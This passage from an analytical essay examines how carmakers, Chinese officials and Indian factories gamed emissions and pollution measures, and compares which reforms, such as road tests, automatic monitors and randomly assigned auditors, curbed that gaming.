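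The gap grew at all ten brands Reynaert and Sallee compared, and still grew when they controlled for the model, the distance driven and the date of each journey. It did not become much more uneven between models, as it might have if makers had gamed the test for only a few models. But the limit applied to every maker, so there was no comparison group, and Reynaert and Sallee called their evidence of gaming "suggestive". Some of the growth may also have come from legitimate technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops.

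They also found that buyers may have gained from the gaming. Suppose that meeting the limit honestly would add €1,500 to a car's price and save its owner €900 in fuel. If the maker games the test instead, the owner avoids the higher price but loses the fuel saving, and is €600 better off. Some buyers will choose the wrong car because they trust the official figure, but if this costs them €50 on average, they are still €550 better off on average.

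In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from misleading buyers. This assumes that buyers already value fuel savings correctly. If buyers undervalue fuel savings, a strict limit benefits them, and gaming removes that benefit. Either way, other people bear the cost of the extra CO2, which Reynaert and Sallee put at $1.2 billion a year for Europe between 2010 and 2014.

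### A new test and a new gap

In September 2017 the EU began replacing its old test with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, first for new models and a year later for all new cars. The new test lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers about twice the distance, reaches higher speeds and takes account of optional equipment. According to drivers' logs, 2018 cars emitted about 30% more than their official figures under the old test, but only 8% more than their figures under the new one. Because both comparisons use the same cars, the gap shrank because the figures became more accurate, not because the cars became cleaner.

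The gap then began to grow again. It had reached 14% for 2022 cars, according to drivers' logs analysed in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), an earlier ICCT report with the same title.

The gap may have grown because makers learned to exploit the new test, or because they inflated their first declared figures and later stopped. The EU planned to base later CO2 targets on the first results from the new test, which gave makers a reason to start with high figures, much as Soviet managers hid capacity to get an easier plan. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU rules, reported that the figures makers declared were on average about 4.5% higher than the ones they had measured. If that had been true of all 2018 cars, the measured figures would have given a gap of about 13% from the start, because $1.08 \times 1.045 = 1.129$. Most of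 the later growth would then have come from makers no longer inflating their figures. The Commission's sample was too small to settle the question.

Since 2021, carmakers have had to fit new fuel-burning cars with a meter that records total fuel use and mileage. Mechanics read the meters during servicing, and some cars send the data to the maker. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 8 million cars and found that, excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap between test and road figures was 18% for 2021 cars and 19% for 2023 cars.

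The drivers' logs come mainly from private owners, while companies buy about 60% of new cars in Europe, and company cars tend to have larger gaps. The logs and the meters therefore do not form a single series rising from 8% to 19%. For the same years, Díaz and colleagues' own analysis of the logs gave only 11 to 12%. Both sources show the gap growing by about 1.5 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, and the logs suggest that it stopped growing in 2024.

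Official emissions from the average new car fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but real emissions on the road fell by an estimated 15%, and by just 1% without battery-electric cars. These estimates may be too low because they compare drivers' logs from 2018 with meter readings from 2023. If the logs understated 2018 emissions by about 5%, the real falls were nearer 19% and 6%. Either way, the official figures exaggerated progress, and most of the real progress came from battery-electric cars, which have no tailpipe emissions in any test.

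### The assumed electric share of plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine for when it runs down, have a much larger gap. Measured by the fuel meters, it rose from 265% for 2021 cars to 401% for 2023 cars, so the 2023 cars emitted about five times their official figure. The meter data covered only 16% of the 2023 plug-in hybrids and may have included too many expensive ones, so the size of the rise is less certain than the size of the gap.

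The laboratory measures a plug-in hybrid's emissions in battery mode and in engine mode. Regulators then combine the two using an assumed electric share, $U$, known as the *utility factor*:

$$\text{official CO}_2 = U \times \text{CO}_2\text{ in battery mode} + (1-U) \times \text{CO}_2\text{ in engine mode}.$$

The share depends on how far the car can go in battery mode. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, give the legal formula for a range of $x$ kilometres:

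$$U = 1 - \exp\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^i\right].$$

The ten constants $c_i$ are fixed. The EU has corrected the formula by raising $d$, which lowers the assumed share for any given range.

A hypothetical plug-in hybrid can go 60 km in battery mode, where it emits nothing, and emits 200 grams of CO2 per kilometre in engine mode. Its owner drives 30% of the distance in battery mode, so the car's actual emissions average 140 grams per kilometre. The last column gives Plötz and colleagues' estimates of the average gap if each rule had applied to about a million real plug-in hybrids from 2021 to 2023.

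| Rule | $d$ (km) | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 (g/km) | Gap for this car | Average gap for real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 | 80% | 40 | 250% | Over 300% |
| From 2025 | 2,200 | 49% | 102 | 37% | About 100% |
| Planned next step | 4,260 | 30% | 140 | 0% | About 40% |

The 250% gap can arise without cheating, but makers still gain from selling cars that have it. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, gives the EU-wide limit for 2025 to 2029 as 93.6 grams, with a fine of €95 per car for each gram above it. According to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (2026), the campaign group Transport & Environment found that plug-in hybrids from 2024 averaged 24 grams officially and 145 on the road.

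A maker that sold equal numbers of these plug-in hybrids and of petrol cars rated at 163 grams would average 93.5 grams and just meet the limit. If the plug-in hybrids counted as 145 grams, the average would be 154 grams and the maker would owe a fine of about €5,700 per car.

### Makers' choices and drivers' habits

Owners charge plug-in hybrids less than regulators assumed. Plötz and colleagues found that the average car covered about 42% of its distance in battery mode. The rules allow the engine to run in this mode as long as the battery is still draining by more than a small amount. Cars used an average of 2.8 litres of fuel per 100 km in battery mode, however often their owners charged them, and 7.4 litres in engine mode.

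These averages allow a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. Together they imply fuel use of

$$0.42 \times 2.8 + 0.58 \times 7.4 = 5.5$$

litres per 100 km, slightly less than the measured average of 5.9. If owners charged enough to drive 80% of the distance in battery mode, the figure would fall to 3.7. If they kept their present habits but battery mode used no fuel, it would fall to 4.3. Drivers' habits therefore seem to matter somewhat more than the cars' design, but neither change alone would come close to the official average of 1.5.

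The two causes also overlap. An engine may start because the driver accelerates hard or turns on the heating, but the maker decides how powerful the electric motor is and when the software starts the engine. Design probably explains some of the differences between brands. Toyota and Renault plug-in hybrids, for example, used relatively little fuel in battery mode.

Some of the charging data are hard to believe. More than 11,000 Porsches had each driven an average of 27,000 km but drawn a total of only 7 kilowatt-hours from the mains, less than one full charge. Plötz and colleagues took this to mean that owners hardly ever plugged them in. But the cars had also covered 23% of their distance in battery mode with the engine off, so either the engine had been recharging the battery or the meters had missed some of the charging.

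### The correction that the Commission wants to delay

The next correction to the electric share, usually called the 2027 step, was due to take effect for new models on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). For a car with an 80 km electric range, the delay would keep the assumed electric share at about 59% instead of cutting it to 38%.

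Car makers had lobbied to cancel the step. They argue that they have invested billions in plug-in hybrids under the existing rules and need time while cheaper Chinese rivals gain ground. The engine maker Horse Powertrain argued against the change in *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry*. The German car makers' association, the VDA, said the freeze would help suppliers and keep plug-in hybrids attractive to buyers. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* reported that the Commission gave "continuity and consistency" as one reason. The Commission also argued that the 80 km threshold would encourage car makers to offer longer electric ranges.

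These are reasons to give makers more time, but they don't show that the current electric share is accurate. Plötz and colleagues found that the cars with longer ranges needed an even larger correction. The VDA had also suggested showing drivers their electric share on the dashboard and requiring them to charge at least every 500 km. Plötz and colleagues estimated that the display would save at most 7 grams per kilometre and compulsory charging another 2 or 3, while real emissions were about 100 grams above the official figure. They calculated that cancelling the 2027 step would add about 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in Germany by 2045.

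As of 5 December 2026, the freeze was still a proposal. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reported that it would apply retroactively from 29 November, and that member states and the European Parliament could still object. LeRaffl reported that a committee of member states would vote on 8 December. The Commission plans to update the electric share regularly from 2030, using data from real driving.

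EU law also requires the Commission to study a broader correction, based on the fuel meters, that could start in 2030. If a maker's gap grew from 18% to 24%, for example, an official 100 grams would count as about 105, since $1.24 / 1.18 = 1.05$. The maker would gain nothing by widening the gap. Dornoff and colleagues argued that the data would be good enough for it to start in 2027.

### Volkswagen and the road test for nitrogen oxides

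The EU cut the NOx limit for diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014. Carmakers met each new limit in the laboratory. But in 2011 David Carslaw and colleagues reported from roadside measurements in Britain that NOx emissions from diesel cars had hardly changed in 15 to 20 years.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a *defeat device*, software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and fully switched on the emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million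 cars worldwide had the software.

Many other diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Some makers had programmed the emission controls to work less in cold weather, and argued that this protected the engine. The EU's highest court later ruled that such programming is illegal if it would operate for most of the year.

The EU had begun preparing a road test before the scandal. An engineer fits a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns and countryside and on motorways. Because traffic and routes vary, a maker can't tune an engine to a known series of speeds. The test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Regulators at first allowed 168 milligrams on the road, about twice the laboratory limit, and then lowered this to 114. A further revision, covered in ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022), lowered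 it to 88 starting in September 2023.

### What roadside measurements found

Roadside sensors provide an independent check on the road test. They shine a beam of light through the exhaust of passing cars and measure the ratio of NOx to CO2, while a camera reads the number plate to identify the model. A single reading lasts less than a second and is unreliable, but the average over thousands of cars is informative. Regulators do not use these readings to approve cars, so carmakers have little reason to design for them.

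In 2018 researchers from the ICCT and its partners published an analysis of more than 700,000 readings, nearly all from before the road test. Among diesels built to the 2014 limit, even the cleanest maker's cars averaged more than twice that limit. Later measurements in several European cities showed that diesels approved with the road test emitted roughly a quarter or less of what diesels sold in the early 2010s did. Most of these newer cars were young when measured, so it is less clear how well their emission controls will last.

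Newer diesels can still exceed the limit in conditions that the road test covers poorly, such as very cold or hot weather, hard acceleration and short trips in town, but the largest excess comes from older cars. In 2023 the ICCT estimated that 13 million diesels with "extreme" NOx emissions and another 6 million with "suspicious" emissions were still on the road in the EU and Britain. The road test applies only to newer cars, so the older ones will keep producing these emissions until owners scrap them or makers repair them.

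### Why nitrogen oxides fell further

The most important difference between the two reforms is probably that makers could no longer sell a new model that emitted too much NOx on the road, whereas regulators still judge their CO2 emissions by the laboratory figure. Regulators do collect road data from millions of fuel meters. The portable analysers also record CO2, but no limit applies to that reading.

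But NOx was also easier to cut. Makers could use existing technology to treat the exhaust with a urea solution and a catalyst, while cutting CO2 means burning less fuel. Fuel use also depends more on the owner than NOx emissions do, especially in a plug-in hybrid. The Volkswagen scandal led to large fines and prosecutions, which made cheating on NOx riskier at about the same time as the road test began. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the fall in NOx came from the test.

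The scandal also pushed buyers away from diesel, whose share of new cars in the EU fell from about half in 2015 to less than a fifth in 2022. This shift reduced total NOx but does not explain the lower roadside readings, which are comparisons between diesels. The shift also made the CO2 limit harder to meet, because petrol cars usually emit more CO2 than similar diesels, and so gave carmakers another reason to sell plug-in hybrids.

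Basing penalties on fuel meter readings would bring the CO2 rules closer to the NOx rules, but it would also give carmakers a reason to tamper with the meters. Carmakers must already show that the meters are accurate, but they build the meters and collect much of the data themselves. Regulators would therefore need to protect the readings, as Chinese officials later tried to do with pollution monitors at factories.

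## Pollution readings in China and India

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported their own air pollution, much as European carmakers now collect data from their own fuel meters. China later installed automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the central government. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator tested two other reforms on randomly chosen factories. These reforms provide some of the strongest evidence that better measurement can make reporting more honest, and some evidence that it can reduce pollution.

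### China's blue-sky days

From 2000 China published a daily air pollution index for its major cities, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that the government also used the index to evaluate local officials. From 2003 a city needed at least 80% blue sky days in a year to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%. The goal was clean air, and the proxy was the number of blue sky days a city reported.

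A city just short of the target had to change very few readings. The 80% target is 292 days in a normal year. A city with 285 genuine blue-sky days could reach it by reporting an index of 99 instead of 102 on seven other days. That would lower its average index for the year by 0.06 points.

This kind of manipulation leaves a gap in the data just above 100, much as it left a spike in English ambulance times at eight minutes. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) looked for such gaps in daily readings from 2001 to 2010 and found them in about half of the cities' figures for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). Suspicious readings tended to come on days when they were hardest to detect. Officials could also have produced a gap honestly by closing factories whenever the index approached 100, but the weather would have made such precise control difficult.

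Chen and colleagues found a similar gap at 100, which grew after 2003. The index still rose and fell with visibility and with satellite measurements of haze, so it contained some real information. But neither check would expose a city that lowered every reading by a quarter, because its figures would have no gap at 100 and would still rise on hazy days.

### Automatic monitors in China

In 2012 China's central government announced a network of automatic stations that would publish readings in real time. Cities joined on different dates, which let researchers measure the earlier dishonesty. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations in 123 cities. They used news reports to find the day each city switched, then compared reported PM10 just before and after. Air quality is unlikely to change suddenly on that day, so a jump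 in the figures should come from the change in reporting.

Reported PM10 rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Greenstone and colleagues found no matching change in satellite measurements. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low, since

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.35} = 0.26.$$

The 35% increase is far more than a city would need to move a few days below 100. Some of it may come from the new equipment, which can give higher readings even if nobody was cheating before. But equipment alone can't easily explain why heavily polluted cities were more likely to have under-reported and richer cities were less likely to.

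The false figures had also misled the public. After the switch, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20%, so people had probably been protecting themselves too little.

### Enforcement near air monitors

Accurate readings reduce pollution only if someone acts on them. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied how local officials responded to new pollution monitors, using the central government's rules for allocating monitors and data on where officials took action against polluters. The monitors led officials to punish local firms more often and choose their targets better, and total pollution fell. These effects came from officials whose careers depended on their performance, and were stronger where readings were harder to manipulate.

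An official judged on a monitor's reading gains more from cleaning up a factory two kilometres away than one 40 kilometres away. Concentrating enforcement near monitors is a form of diversion, and it could leave distant factories free to pollute. But total pollution fell, so officials cannot simply have moved the problem out of the monitors' range. Monitors also tend to stand in built-up areas, so cleaning the air around them may protect more people than spreading the same effort evenly would.

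### Factories upstream and downstream of water monitors

The displacement is clearer in China's rivers. In 2003 the central government installed several hundred water monitoring stations, set targets for them, and began using the readings to help decide which local officials to promote. Rivers carry pollution in one direction, so a station can detect waste from factories upstream but not from those downstream.

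*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream of a monitoring station with factories just downstream, which should otherwise be similar because they are close together on the same river. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the study, *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, the upstream factories emitted 57% less pollution. They were also 24% less productive, mostly because they had invested in equipment to meet tighter rules. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, and factories more than a few kilometres upstream were almost unaffected.

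The 57% figure compares neighbouring factories, so the fall in total pollution must have been much smaller. Suppose three factories each discharge 100 tonnes of waste a year. One is just upstream of a monitoring station, one just downstream, and one 20 kilometres upstream. If officials make only the first factory cut its waste to 43 tonnes, the total falls by 19%, from 300 tonnes to 243.

This behaviour continued well beyond the first years of the targets. He, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, describe an internal document from December 2017 in which one city government ordered a list of polluting firms to shut until the city's three stations recorded water that met the national standard. Accurate readings taken during the shutdown could still reveal little about the river's water quality during the rest of the year.

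Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied water pollution rules for the Yangtze in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*. The rules focused on chemical oxygen demand, a general measure of organic waste, so local officials had weak incentives to reduce more harmful pollutants outside that focus, such as petroleum. The rules were also stricter in some places than in others, and polluting industry moved upstream, where its waste could harm more of the river.

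Automatic water stations seem to have helped despite these problems. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated that the stations reduced wastewater from upstream counties by 22%, and that deaths from digestive diseases fell by 2.26 per 10,000 people. Deaths are a valuable independent check, but the effect is surprisingly large, and other improvements in the same counties could have contributed to it.

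### Tampering with the new monitors

Automation made it harder to invent a reading, but people could still interfere with the air or water that reached the monitor. In October 2016 police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Consultants were also helping factories falsify their emissions data. That December, China's highest court and its chief prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

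Later evidence suggests some problems remained. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China*, in Respiratory Therapy, describes a comparison of local stations with monitors at American embassies and consulates in five large cities. The readings differed significantly, though monitors in different parts of a city will never agree exactly. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study discussed at a conference in May 2026, links a monitoring reform to new collusion through procurement, followed by under-reporting.

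Factories may also have learned to release waste when it rains, because rain can dilute it. Residents have complained of foul smells and discoloured water in wet weather. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes research that used daily readings from 147 automatic stations between 2014 and 2019 to test whether the practice is widespread. *E vs G*, a paper on Chinese companies, links the automatic air monitors to manipulation of company earnings, which may be another form of displacement.

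### How the Gujarat audit trial worked

China's central government bypassed the local officials who had reported the readings, while researchers in Gujarat kept the people who took the readings but changed whose approval they depended on.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times to test the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the usual system the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business.

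Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the tests and making up the results.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the new system, and the others kept the old one.

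| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A common pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat tests | None planned | An unannounced repeat of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat tests, usually within a couple of weeks, for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Like the road test for European cars, these visits were hard to prepare for, because plants and auditors did not know when they would happen.

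In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000, so the regulator could reward accuracy without spending more on auditors.

### Honest reports and cleaner plants

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also repeated tests at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. These tests showed that the ordinary audits were very unreliable. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in chimney gas, and that 73% of plants were in the narrow range of 75–100% of the limit. In the repeat tests, 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range.

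Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant meeting the standard, compared with about 5% under the new system, a fall of roughly 80%. The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11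 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but many remained above the limit. This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. Among the cases it acted on, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of those where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to improve, even when its pollution was reported honestly.

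### Better measurement or better incentives?

Auditors took readings in almost the same way under the new system, testing for the same pollutants with the same methods. But random assignment and payment from a common pool changed their incentives, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor or refuse to pay for an unwelcome result. The higher fee covered the cost of doing the work.

The repeat tests improved the measure by giving the regulator a second reading that neither the plant nor its auditor controlled. They also changed incentives, since an auditor who lied now risked exposure. The bonus for accuracy depended on these tests, because nobody could otherwise have known which auditors were accurate.

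The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to combine the parts. Plants would still prefer lenient auditors if repeat tests were the only change, and random assignment alone might not stop a badly paid auditor from making up the readings.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus mattered. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar change under the old system. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent retest of their work at one of them, which suggests that the risk of a repeat test mattered too. But neither the bonus nor the timing of these effects was assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

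The audits covered only two years, and the people doing the repeat tests might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely in 2015, so at least part of the reform continued after the trial, but that does not show whether later auditors kept reporting honestly.

### Continuous monitors in Surat

An auditor who visits three times a year still misses most of what a plant emits. Gujarat's next reform put devices in factory chimneys to measure particulates continuously. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of these devices in Surat.

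In the earlier trial, the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. The regulator had far more information than before and could use the continuous readings to decide where to send inspectors. But by law it could still penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person.

The second trial gave the readings financial consequences. All 318 plants had to install monitors, and 162 were randomly assigned to a market in pollution permits. The other 156 stayed under the old rules. Because both groups had monitors, the difference between them shows the effect of the market and its penalties.

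The regulator capped total particulate emissions from the plants in the market and issued one permit for each kilogram. It gave plants 80% of the permits free and sold the rest at auction. Plants could then trade permits. At the end of the period, a plant paid a fine of twice the maximum permit price for each kilogram its permits did not cover. The regulator took the fine from a deposit the plant had already paid.

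In an example based on the study's cost estimates, two plants each emit 1,090 kilograms. At a price of 11.25 rupees per permit, the plant that can cut pollution more cheaply reduces its emissions to 366 kilograms and sells 724 permits. The other plant buys them and emits 1,814 kilograms. Total emissions are unchanged, but both plants save money.

### What the price on emissions achieved

Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than the others and held enough permits in 99% of cases. Before the trial, only about two thirds of these plants had met the old rule, which instead limited the concentration of emissions. The researchers estimated that trading cut the cost of reaching any given level of emissions by 11%.

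Trading was only part of the change. The regulator also lowered the total limit from 280 tonnes a month to 170 after early readings and low permit prices showed that the first limit was too loose. This resembles the Soviet ratchet effect, although one plant could do little to influence the limit by hiding how cheaply it could cut emissions. A stricter ordinary limit with automatic fines might also have reduced pollution, but the trial did not test one.

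A plant in the market might have switched off its monitor when its emissions were high. The regulator therefore filled missing periods with assumed emissions, using figures that became more punitive as more data went missing. Plants in the market soon sent more complete data than plants outside it. The estimated fall in emissions was substantial under every method the researchers reported for filling the remaining gaps, though its size varied with the method.

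A more serious weakness is that the emissions figures came from the same monitors that determined what plants in the market had to pay, so those plants had much more reason than the others to tamper with them. In the audit trial, a separate survey measured pollution after the audits had ended. The Surat result is strong evidence that a price changed the readings, and weaker but still good evidence that it changed emissions by the same amount.

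The monitors cost about $5,000 per plant each year. Greenstone and colleagues estimated that the health benefits of cutting pollution by 30% at all of Surat's coal-burning and similar plants would be at least 25 times the cost. That estimate depends heavily on how much longer people live when the air is cleaner, which the trial did not measure.

The market ran from September 2019 to April 2021, but a pandemic lockdown interrupted it, so the results cover only about a year of trading. Gujarat kept the market, added the comparison plants in September 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad a year later. Because every plant from the trial is now in the market, researchers can no longer use the original comparison to see whether plants learn to game the monitors.

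## What separates the reforms that worked from those that did not

Honest audits in Gujarat led factories to pollute less. Monitors on China's rivers led officials to clean up factories just upstream of the stations and neglect those just downstream. The table compares these reforms with the others. Cars and pollution readings have two rows each because the reforms within each case had different results.

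In the last column, "curbed" means proxy pursuit fell and no clear substitute appeared. "Displaced" means a substitute appeared and there is no good evidence of an overall fall. "Both" means a substitute appeared but part of the improvement survived. The word in brackets shows how much confidence the evidence allows.

| Case | What improved | Who controlled the reading | Independent check | Where effort went next | Verdict |
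|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories | Sales and profit, then net output, replaced gross output | Factories reported output and officials set prices | None for any single reform | Goods with generous prices or allowances | Displaced (low) |
| Job-training centres | Follow-up after 13 weeks, then wage records | Centres, then employers | An experiment found the 13-week measures little use as a guide to gains | Help that stopped at week 13, then fewer registrations | Displaced (moderate) |
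| Schools | Longer tasks in Kentucky, Progress 8 in England | Examiners, but schools could coach pupils and choose courses | Most of Kentucky's gains did not appear on other tests | Old test questions, an easy computing certificate | Both (moderate) |
| English hospitals and ambulances | Stricter rules for starting and stopping the clock | Hospitals and ambulance services | No sign of harm from the new ambulance clock, but little data on survival | Removals from waiting lists, under a separate target | Both (low) |
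| Medicare | Payment by diagnosis, then a stricter list of diagnoses | Private plans supplied diagnoses | Death rates suggested no fall in overpayment after 2004 | Cheaper patients with the same score, more diagnoses | Both (moderate) |
| Company earnings | Tighter rules on accounts | Companies, with stricter auditing | Mixed evidence from later performance | Possibly cuts to research | Curbed, perhaps displaced (low) |
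| Cars: CO2 | A more realistic laboratory test | Carmakers and laboratories | Drivers' fuel logs showed a smaller gap, which then grew | Plug-in hybrids with flattering official figures | Both (high) |
| Cars: NOx | A test on public roads | Engineers with portable analysers | Roadside readings fell by roughly three quarters or more | No clear substitute | Curbed (moderate) |
| Pollution: China | Automatic monitors | Central government | Satellites showed no rise in haze when reported pollution jumped | Areas near monitors, factories downstream, tampering | Both (high) |
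| Pollution: Gujarat | Randomly assigned auditors and repeat tests | Auditors whom the plants did not choose or pay | A separate survey found less pollution | Nothing found in two years | Curbed (high) |

Gujarat's rating is high because researchers assigned the plants at random and measured their pollution separately. The roadside readings leave little doubt that newer diesels emit less NOx, but the Volkswagen prosecutions came at about the same time as the road test, so it is unclear how much of the reduction the test caused. The Soviet verdict is based mostly on what each target rewarded. For Medicare, researchers still disagree about how much plans kept selecting cheaper members after 2004.

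### Five possible explanations

Giving the measured party less control over the readings greatly reduced false records in Chinese cities and at Gujarat's factories. Job-training centres could not edit employers' wage records either, but they responded by registering fewer people who looked hard to place. Independent measurement can stop manipulation without stopping diversion, as the multitask model predicts. It is also not always necessary. English emergency departments timed their own patients, yet they seem to have falsified few records, and the four-hour target probably saved lives.

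Reformers often try to measure something closer to the final outcome. The road test did this for NOx, and emissions fell. The 13-week follow-up did it for job training, but usually predicted trainees' gains no better than the measures it replaced. Gujarat's new audits measured nothing closer to the outcome than the old ones had, and the plants still became cleaner. Some outcomes are also known too late to use. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives the example of academic journals, whose editors would ideally know whether other researchers can replicate a study before accepting it.

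The number of valuable things left unmeasured should matter too. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem from AI research. Suppose several things are good, each uses up limited resources, and someone maximises a proxy that covers only some of them. Everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to it could have raised the proxy instead.

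In Neth's example there are two goods, $x$ and $y$, and what matters is their total. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best possible result is about 3.3 of each, or 6.6 in total. Maximising $x$ alone gives about 4.25 of $x$ and no $y$, which is a loss for an institution that started with 3 of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. So the same proxy can improve a bad school and damage a good one.

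A minimum standard for $y$ makes the proxy much safer. If $y$ cannot fall below 2, $x$ stops at 4 and the total is 6, so neither institution ends up worse off. The measure of $y$ can be crude, as long as it shows when $y$ has fallen too far. For example, a limit on delays to follow-up appointments might have protected the English eye patients who lost their sight.

But a reform can fail even when little is left to measure. A car's CO2 emissions are a single physical quantity, yet the gap between laboratory and road emissions grew again after the reform. Emergency departments, by contrast, do much that the four-hour target did not measure, yet their patients seem to have benefited from the target.

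High stakes encourage gaming, as the rise in cheating in Chicago's weakest classrooms showed, but they can also encourage real improvement. When carmakers could not sell new models that failed the NOx road test, emissions fell. Hospital waits fell further in England than in Scotland, where managers faced no comparable threats. In Surat, continuous monitors alone had no effect on emissions. What the stakes reward also matters. Gujarat's auditors earned more for accurate readings, whether high or low.

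The last possible explanation is that reforms worked when the measured party could not block the next correction. English schools could not save the computing certificate, and the government announced its removal the same year entries surged. European carmakers lobbied against the next correction for plug-in hybrids, and the Commission has proposed delaying it for many models. The insurer Humana persuaded a court to strike down Medicare's new audit rule. The Soviet Union is the main counterexample, because planners kept correcting their indicators and factories still found new ways to meet them.

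John and colleagues argue that the regulator's position matters too, because proxies stay closer to the goal when their failure also hurts the regulator. Suppose a company rewards its sales staff for making many phone calls, and they keep each call too short to sell anything. Revenue falls and the company may eventually go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to fix the measure. The argument helps explain why Soviet regional officials, who needed good figures themselves, tolerated fraud. It is less helpful for company earnings, because pressure from the stock market is part of why managers cut research.

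Ten rows are too few to separate explanations that tend to occur together. In both Gujarat's audits and the NOx road test, the polluter could not easily prepare for the reading, and somebody stood to lose from a bad reading. Evidence from the Surat monitors suggests that a reading achieves little without consequences, but no case shows how much unpredictability adds by itself.

### The proxy treadmill

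In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent for each tail instead. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began breeding rats for the reward. When the programme ended, people released these rats, and the city had more than ever.

John and colleagues use this story to introduce their general account. In what they call the *proxy treadmill*, people find an easy way to raise a proxy, the regulator raises the required level or changes the measure, and people then look for a way around the new rule. John and colleagues expect measures to become unstable, scores to inflate and rules to become more elaborate. Medicare's risk score fits this account well because it grew much more elaborate as plans adapted to it.

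A poor measure can survive even when everyone knows its faults. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, but gave up the policy after no other university followed and students began to rank Princeton lower.

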